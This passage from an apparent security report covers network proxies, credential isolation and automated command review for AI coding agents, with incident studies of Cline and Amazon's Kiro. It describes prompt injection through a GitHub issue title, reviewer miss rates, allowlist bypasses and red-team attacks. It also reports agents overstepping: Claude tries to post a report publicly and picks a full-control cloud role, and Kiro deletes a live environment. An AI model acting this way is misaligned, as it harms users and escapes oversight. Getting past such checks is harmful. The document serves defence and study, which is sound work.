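The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to see more than the site's name. An encrypted connection normally runs from the program to the website, which proves its identity with a certificate. A decrypting proxy accepts the program's connection itself and opens a second one to the site. It presents a certificate it issued, which the program accepts only if the operator has configured the program to trust the proxy as an issuer.

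The proxy can then check that the request matches the site name and apply much finer rules. GitHub's firewall offers decryption as an option, mainly so that an operator can allow one organisation's projects on a site and block the rest. Such a rule would fix the problem with github.com in Codex's preset. Docker's rules can match a request's method as well as its path, which helps when a project needs to download from a service but never upload.

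The first drawback of a decrypting proxy is that programs must trust its certificate. The INNOQ developer rejected this kind of proxy because every program in the VM that keeps its own list of trusted issuers would have needed the new certificate. Anthropic says Claude Code trusts the operating system's list by default, but the tools that the agent runs may not. Some programs accept only a particular certificate for a given site and stop working behind a decrypting proxy.

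Decryption also lets the proxy read passwords, access tokens and private code, so an attacker who took over the proxy could collect them. Anyone who stole the proxy's signing key could impersonate websites to programs that trust the proxy's certificate. GitHub limits this risk by creating a new certificate for each session, valid for at most one day, installing it only in the agent's container and deleting the key afterwards. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar design, with a separate short-lived certificate issuer for each sandbox. Both designs are safer than using one permanent certificate for a whole company.

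GitHub leaves decryption off by default. Without it, the proxy can't spot stolen data inside a request, but connections stay encrypted from end to end and the agent's tools need no changes. This is a sensible starting point if the allowlist is short and the agent holds little of value. Decryption is worth turning on when the allowlist has to include a large public site and the agent works with data that must not leak.

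Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials, but it doesn't filter the content. Operators who want content filtering have to supply their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses don't apply to traffic through that proxy, so it has to provide those controls as well.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

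Anthropic recommends running a proxy outside the sandbox to handle credentials. The agent sends a request without a password or token, and the proxy adds the right one before forwarding the request. A hijacked agent then has no token to steal. The operator can also replace a token in one place and see in one log where the proxy used it.

Cloudflare compares this with two alternatives. Giving the agent an ordinary token is the simplest, but the operator has to trust that the token will not leak. The agent can also receive proof of its identity and exchange it for a short-lived token. This limits the damage from a leak, but many services do not support it.

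Claude Code's version of the idea, which Anthropic calls masking, gives commands a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy swaps in the real value on requests to allowed sites, which requires decrypting the traffic. If decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the site unchanged and the login fails without exposing the token. Operators should name the sites for each token, because otherwise the proxy will swap in the real value on requests to any site on the allowlist. On a Mac, Claude Code cannot mask credential files, so it blocks access to them, and tools that need those files do not work in the sandbox.

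Two arrangements avoid decryption. Claude Code can send its model requests unencrypted to a proxy on the same machine, which adds the key and encrypts the requests before forwarding them. INNOQ's set-up could use this to remove the model keys from the VM. For other services, the operator can provide a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. Anthropic's example is a git tool that passes the agent's commands to a proxy, which logs in to the code server.

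GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a product built on this principle. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in GitHub Actions and aims to give them no secrets. A proxy holds the authentication tokens for the model, and a separate gateway holds those for MCP servers. GitHub acknowledges that restricting access can make agents less useful, because coding agents need many of the programs and files on the machine. It therefore lets the agent read the machine's files but replaces selected folders with empty ones.

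An agent can still do harm with a credential it cannot see. If the proxy attaches a token that can delete a project, the agent can delete the project. GitHub therefore holds back everything an agent tries to publish until the agent has finished. Automatic checks then remove secrets and unwanted links and enforce limits, such as no more than three proposed code changes per run. Giving the token fewer permissions is easier and provides part of this protection.

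The Claude Cowork case shows that a proxy also needs to reject unrecognised credentials. The stolen files went to the attacker's account, so protecting the user's own token would not have stopped the theft. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that VM. Checking the site's name could not have blocked the attacker's token, because the token is inside the request.

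### A checklist for testing the block

A sandbox can start normally and still fail to restrict the network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a bug, since fixed, in Anthropic's sandbox runtime before version 0.0.16. When the operator chose the strictest policy, which allowed no domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network limits and could leave the network open. INCIBE lists the severity as low. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but the operator can set it to exit instead.

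The following tests need only harmless requests with no real data in them:

1. **Test from the agent's position.** Have the agent run each test command. In Claude Code, a command that the developer types usually runs outside the sandbox and shows nothing about it.
2. **Request one allowed site and one unlisted site.** The first request should succeed and the second should fail. Both should appear in the proxy's log with the time and the site's name.
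3. **Repeat both requests with the proxy settings switched off.** Neither should connect directly. If the firewall redirects traffic, the allowed request may still succeed, but it has to appear in the proxy's log.
4. **Look for a record of what the firewall dropped.** Squid cannot log traffic that never reaches it, and INNOQ's published rules drop such traffic without a log entry. GitHub's firewall records blocked name lookups, for example.
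5. **Try other kinds of traffic.** Include a lookup through an unapproved DNS server and a connection that is not a web request.
6. **Test from everything the agent can start or call.** This includes containers, MCP servers and the agent's built-in web tools, which may follow different rules.
7. **Empty the allowlist and test again.** Every outside request should fail.
8. **Stop the proxy, then restart the machine.** Nothing should get out while the proxy is down, and the same limits should apply after the restart.
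9. **Try to change the controls from the agent's account.** It should not be able to edit the firewall rules, the allowlist or the logs.
10. **Repeat the tests after every update** to the agent, the sandbox, the container software or the operating system.

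## Claude Code: how well people and an automated reviewer catch dangerous commands

Network limits can keep an agent away from strangers' servers, but its actions on the systems it is allowed to reach still need review. In Claude Code, a person can review them by answering approval prompts, or an automated reviewer can do so in a setting Anthropic calls auto mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence from usage figures, a controlled study and tests by outside firms. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer did at least as well as people on every measure.

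### What the approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (Anthropic reported 93% in March). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are inattentive, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, such as running the tests or listing files. If 97 of every 100 were harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve exactly 97. Measuring attention would require knowing how many of the approved commands were dangerous, and the usage figures don't include that.

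Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object to some requests. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and they have no such reason to reject a command that lists files. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects what people are asked to approve as well as how carefully they decide.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden, because switching prompts off is a deliberate choice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

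Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run any program, which is nearly the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. It also doesn't say how many sessions without prompts ran in a container or virtual machine, where turning prompts off can be reasonable, as it was for the INNOQ developer.

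Independent evidence also suggests that people approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

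Developers who knew about the risks didn't report reviewing more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may differ.

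Apart from fatigue, users may make bad decisions because the prompt doesn't give them enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a script can look routine even when the script deletes something.

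### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text changed. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

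The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved and that people refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
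| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an operator used both checks and blocked any command that either one flagged, the number of dangerous commands caught would rise from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). That is a very small gain for having a person answer every prompt.

If people's mistakes had nothing to do with the reviewer's, people would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 16. They refused only 6, so some commands seem to have been hard for both. The other 110, about a tenth of the total, passed both checks. Only another layer, such as a sandbox or an account without permission to delete anything, could stop them or limit the damage.

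People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data. However, people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous prompt late or whether it chose at random when to show it.

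Fatigue can't explain most of the failures in any case. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and sells the product it tested, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a week of work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Real developers could do better or worse than 13.6%, though they would have to do far better to match the reviewer.

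The planted commands may have been relatively easy for the automated reviewer to catch. The researchers inserted them from outside, so the commands probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, and the reviewer checks for that kind of mismatch. It is worse at catching dangerous commands that resemble the user's request.

The published results also leave out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. Anthropic's March figures suggest that false alarms are rare in ordinary use, but those figures come from a different test.

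People did much better in a smaller independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. Those who decided on each action stopped 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than the rule-writers did, and those with the automated reviewer stopped 14.5 points more than the rule-writers. The difference between the first two groups may be due to chance.

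Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers, who had to notice one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. People may judge an agent's actions reasonably well when prompts are few and problems are common, but ordinary use of Claude Code meets neither condition.

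Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automated reviewer is a better safeguard than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each action goes through up to three steps, and the first one that applies normally settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules.
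2. Claude Code allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, which the developer can check and undo through version control. Some protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, still need review.
3. The automated reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the reviewer. Narrow rules still apply.

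The reviewer reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. A stranger's project can come with its own CLAUDE.md, so a developer should read it before starting the agent. The reviewer still doesn't see tool results or the agent's explanations, but Claude Code now checks some facts itself and passes them to the reviewer. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes in git, it checks whether there are any. It also checks whether code is being sent to a public or private destination.

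In March, Anthropic described the review as having two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most reviews therefore take little time and compute.

The reviewer's rules vary in strength, according to Anthropic. A hard denial blocks an action even if the user asked for it. By default, this covers data theft, such as sending private code to an outside site. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A soft denial covers destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. An exception in the settings can lift a soft denial, and so can a user's request for that exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

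In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. In another case, the user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control over the company's cloud account. The reviewer caught the mismatch.

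When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Unattended runs work differently because nobody can answer a prompt. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, however, Claude keeps working but the blocked action doesn't run. An agent could keep trying different approaches all night, so operators should set their own time limit or an alert for repeated blocks.

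A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for text that looks like prompt injection and adds a warning before they reach Claude. The hostile text still gets through, so this protection depends on Claude following the warning, with the reviewer as a second barrier.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session, and the restriction can be lost with the message that stated it, whereas a deny rule stays in force.

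### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

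The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid.

The 17% figure is about 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out anything nobody noticed.

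In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

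*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested this weakness with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but deliberately left open which systems the agent should touch or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the evaluation, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The 81% therefore includes both actions the reviewer misjudged and edits to project files, which auto mode leaves unreviewed by design. It is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but the evaluation does show that vague requests are risky and that an agent can sometimes use a file edit to do what the reviewer would have blocked as a command.

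Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the project and its data. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

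Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes work more generally. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% is not an estimate for real traffic.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but describes design problems that remain difficult, including when to block a harmful change to a script. The change does nothing until somebody runs or publishes the script, so a reviewer that blocks the edit may interrupt harmless work, while one that waits has fewer chances to act. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewer waits in some cases. For example, if an edit would make an automated job send a secret to a new destination, the reviewer blocks the change when the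 agent tries to commit or publish it.

Apollo also asks how much a reviewer should see. More context helps it judge an action but gives hostile text more ways to influence it. Anthropic adds only selected facts, which is a sensible compromise.

### The prompt-injection test and the comparison with Codex

Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Each scenario included hostile text meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data or commit financial fraud. The firm ran every scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model in each setting. It used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

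| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models without prompts or a reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

Even without a reviewer, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models but very little about Anthropic's reviewer. Auto-review had a harder task and prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded under full access. OpenAI has since tested Auto-review on records of a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

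Other details limit the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so the test didn't include the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. The attackers tuned their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting it to the model in use. The 720 attempts repeat only 72 scenarios, so a result of zero successful attacks doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 4% across similar scenarios.

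Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time, and in a few runs auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful program (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Both recommend running agents in a sandbox, with restricted outbound access and no valuable credentials.

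### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database (one that serves real users). Among auto mode sessions, the figure was 2.4%. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

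These are shares of flagged sessions, so they may not reflect the risk in all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. If 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions were harmful, the rates would be 6% and about 2%, even though auto mode had more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

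Users also choose their mode, and if they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review well. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the controlled study is much better evidence because people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

### Reviewing the plan or each step

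People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they have more to contribute before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the project and proposes changes, normally without editing the code. The developer can revise, reject or approve the plan. After approving it, they can let auto mode handle the work or approve each edit themselves.

This suits what developers say they look out for. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 54% when it picks a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A plan lets the developer check the task and the approach together, while changing course is still easy.

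Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code. A plan to "update the database settings" could also describe either a harmless edit or a disastrous one. Some systems therefore add a later check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of the plan and then of the finished code change.

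*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found across three user studies that people missed small but important errors when reading full records of an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. For code, examining the actual changes is probably better than reading these records. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although the survey can't show that one habit causes the other.

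### When an approved command does something else

An allowlist of commands avoids many prompts, but it approves a command based on its wording, while the damage depends on what the command does. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-22708. MITRE's public record, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), reproduces the description from Cursor's advisory, GHSA-82wg-qcm4-fp2w.

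The flaw affected Cursor users who let the agent run commands automatically from an allowlist. Some commands built into the shell could run without approval even though they weren't on the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to run them and change environment variables, which could make a trusted command behave differently even though its text hadn't changed. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. The record, published in January 2026, rates its severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, and lists no known exploitation.

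MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a similar, earlier flaw that let an attacker run commands outside the allowlist. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. When the security company HiddenLayer (2025) reported another weakness, Cursor replied that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox. Users who had replaced approval prompts with an allowlist may well have expected stronger protection.

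Claude Code has a milder version of the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow allow rule can let through a command with a destructive option, because the rule approves the command before the reviewer sees it. Operators can turn on `classifyAllShell`, which suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode and sends nearly every such command to the reviewer. This slows the agent, but it's worth doing for projects with many old, forgotten rules.

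A reviewer that reads only the command has the same difficulty in principle. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that had the same request and command, but the command ran a harmful tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Reviewers that relied on text blocked both alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both. Caper, the system built on this idea, blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

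### Keeping a person on production changes

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, it said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Some customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as ones that delete whole folders. One engineer there also returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Anthropic selected these accounts for its own website, but they show that even satisfied users don't rely on auto mode for everything.

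People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the study, but the advice makes more sense if prompts are rare and the person knows that each one matters. An operator can leave auto mode on for routine work and write ask rules for the few commands that change live systems. These rules apply before the reviewer runs and always trigger a prompt. Like allow rules, they match only a command's usual wording, so Anthropic suggests using a hook to inspect the whole command when a firmer check is needed.

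Too many ask rules would recreate the original problem. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. A deny rule is safer for actions that should never be allowed.

The strongest checkpoint is outside the agent's session. Even in auto mode, a code server can refuse changes to its main branch until a second person approves them. That person reviews the finished change when they choose, without having answered the fifty earlier prompts. The company can also withhold production credentials from the agent and let a separate release system use them after that approval, so a dangerous command missed during the session cannot directly reach the live system.

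## Cline and Amazon Kiro: agents that held more authority than their task needed

An agent can help cause serious damage without contacting any unapproved site. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm, the registry its users normally install it from. Two months earlier, an Amazon cloud service went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system. Any workable list of allowed sites would have included npm and Amazon's own systems.

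### How strangers' text came near Cline's publishing credentials

Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request). According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 the team added a GitHub Actions job that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue, to have it read the issue and write a first reply. Any GitHub user could trigger the job, and Claude could run shell commands in it.

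The job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that a hostile title could make Claude run a stranger's code. Claude did so every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project.

The job formally had few privileges. It could read the project's code and write to issues, and the only valuable secret it held directly was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. A different job, which released a test version of Cline every night, held the publishing credentials. But both jobs used the same cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. Any job on a project's main branch can use this cache, even if its instructions never mention it. Code running in the issue-reading job could therefore tamper with files that the job with the publishing credentials later loaded.

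Those credentials could also publish Cline's main releases, not just its nightly test versions. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, so one that can release the nightly extension can also release the main one. On npm, Cline used a single package for both nightly and finished versions of its command-line tool. An agent that sorted bug reports could therefore reach, through one shared folder, credentials that could update every user's copy of Cline.

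### Five unanswered messages and a missed token

Khan tried to reach Cline five times before going public. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public GitHub records to work out what the intruder did in the meantime.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and then to the chief executive, and neither replies |
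| 28 January | An unknown person opens a hostile issue on Cline's project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
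| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm with a token that Cline had failed to revoke |

The intruder acted 12 days before Khan's article appeared, so the article can't have given them the idea. Bargury thinks they found Khan's test copy of the project, which was public at the time. Researchers who test an unfixed flaw should keep their test copies private. Even so, Cline had the report for almost four weeks before the hostile issue appeared, and the eventual fix took half an hour. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

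The failed token replacement was a separate mistake. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. Cline also audited every release up to 9 February and correctly found nothing unauthorised, but that didn't show whether the exposed token still worked. Cline could have found out by trying to log in with it.

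Accounts differ on when Cline noticed that its work was incomplete. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's article, gives the date as 11 February. Cline's messages to Khan are better evidence, and they show that the company still believed on 11 February that the work was complete. It corrected itself on 17 February, after the unauthorised release.

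### How many users it affected

The unauthorised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and seven minutes later marked the bad one as deprecated, which warns users against it. According to Cline's advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republished as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, to the user's machine. Cline itself worked as before, and its editor extensions were unaffected.

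*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads of the version. Automated build machines also download packages, so the number of people affected is unknown and may be smaller. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) counted 418,545 downloads of Cline over the surrounding 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The 4,000 downloads therefore look like ordinary traffic from automated machines and from people who had no reason to be suspicious.

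The security companies disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith pointed out that OpenClaw can run commands and read files across a machine, and that it normally runs a service in the background. Plate said that the script neither installed nor started that service, and that the attack was more like a prank. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

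Plate is probably right about the harm done. But Bargury's objection to Cline's "low" severity rating is also fair, because the same token could have delivered malicious code to the same machines. Only the intruder's choice of package kept the damage small. A company handling such an incident should base its response on the access the intruder had.

StepSecurity's software flagged the release within 14 minutes, but it stayed available for almost eight hours because an outside company can't withdraw somebody else's package. Users can protect themselves by waiting before they accept new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that enforces this wait, two days by default, which would have kept this release out but also delays urgent security fixes. npm's July 2026 change to install scripts would probably have blocked the release too.

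Cline removed its issue-reading and code-review agents and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle release credentials. According to grith's summary of the post-mortem, Cline also moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials, added checks for credential replacement, started work on deadlines for answering vulnerability reports, and commissioned outside audits of its build systems.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

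The Amazon incident involved no attacker. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to a summary in The Decoder. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees also described another incident involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

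Employees said in the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers in both incidents made their changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the December outage to Reuters but said it affected a single service. That service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and it was interrupted in one of the company's 39 regions. In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that no customers had contacted it about the problem and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same thing. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro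 asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts differ less on the facts than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. Both describe a limited outage, although Amazon calls it brief and does not address the 13-hour figure. The other incident is harder to assess. Amazon first said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service" and later said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident was confined to an internal system.

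Amazon has a good point about the cause, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had not included the right to delete it. But even if a person could have made the same mistake, they may not have been as likely to make it. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to clear up a test environment, but most engineers would hesitate to do it to a live one. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

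The press account depends on anonymous employees and an internal review that outsiders can't check. It also leaves unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion when prompted or had switched the prompts off. Most plausibly, Kiro decided on the deletion and the access settings allowed it. An operator can fix access settings much more reliably than an agent's judgement, and Amazon fixed its settings by requiring peer review for production access.

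### Keeping secrets away from jobs that read public input

This control would have made the most difference in the Cline incident. Cline had partly followed it, because the job that read issues did not hold the publishing credentials. The control also has to cover indirect routes, so a job that holds secrets shouldn't load anything a public-facing job could have written. Otherwise the two jobs together can complete the lethal trifecta.

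Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed, with no shell and no ability to edit. He also advised against using caches in any job with publishing credentials. These restrictions have modest drawbacks. Release builds take a few minutes longer without caches, and an agent without a shell can't run the code to check whether a reported bug is real, though it can still label the issue and draft a reply.

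Somebody also has to notice when a new job breaks the rule. Robert, who audits companies' cloud settings, recommends treating the files that define automated jobs as production code and requiring the security team to review them. Khan notes that the security company Aikido had publicly described the same misconfiguration, so an informed reviewer could have recognised it. These reviews slow down small changes, and a small open-source project may have no security team.

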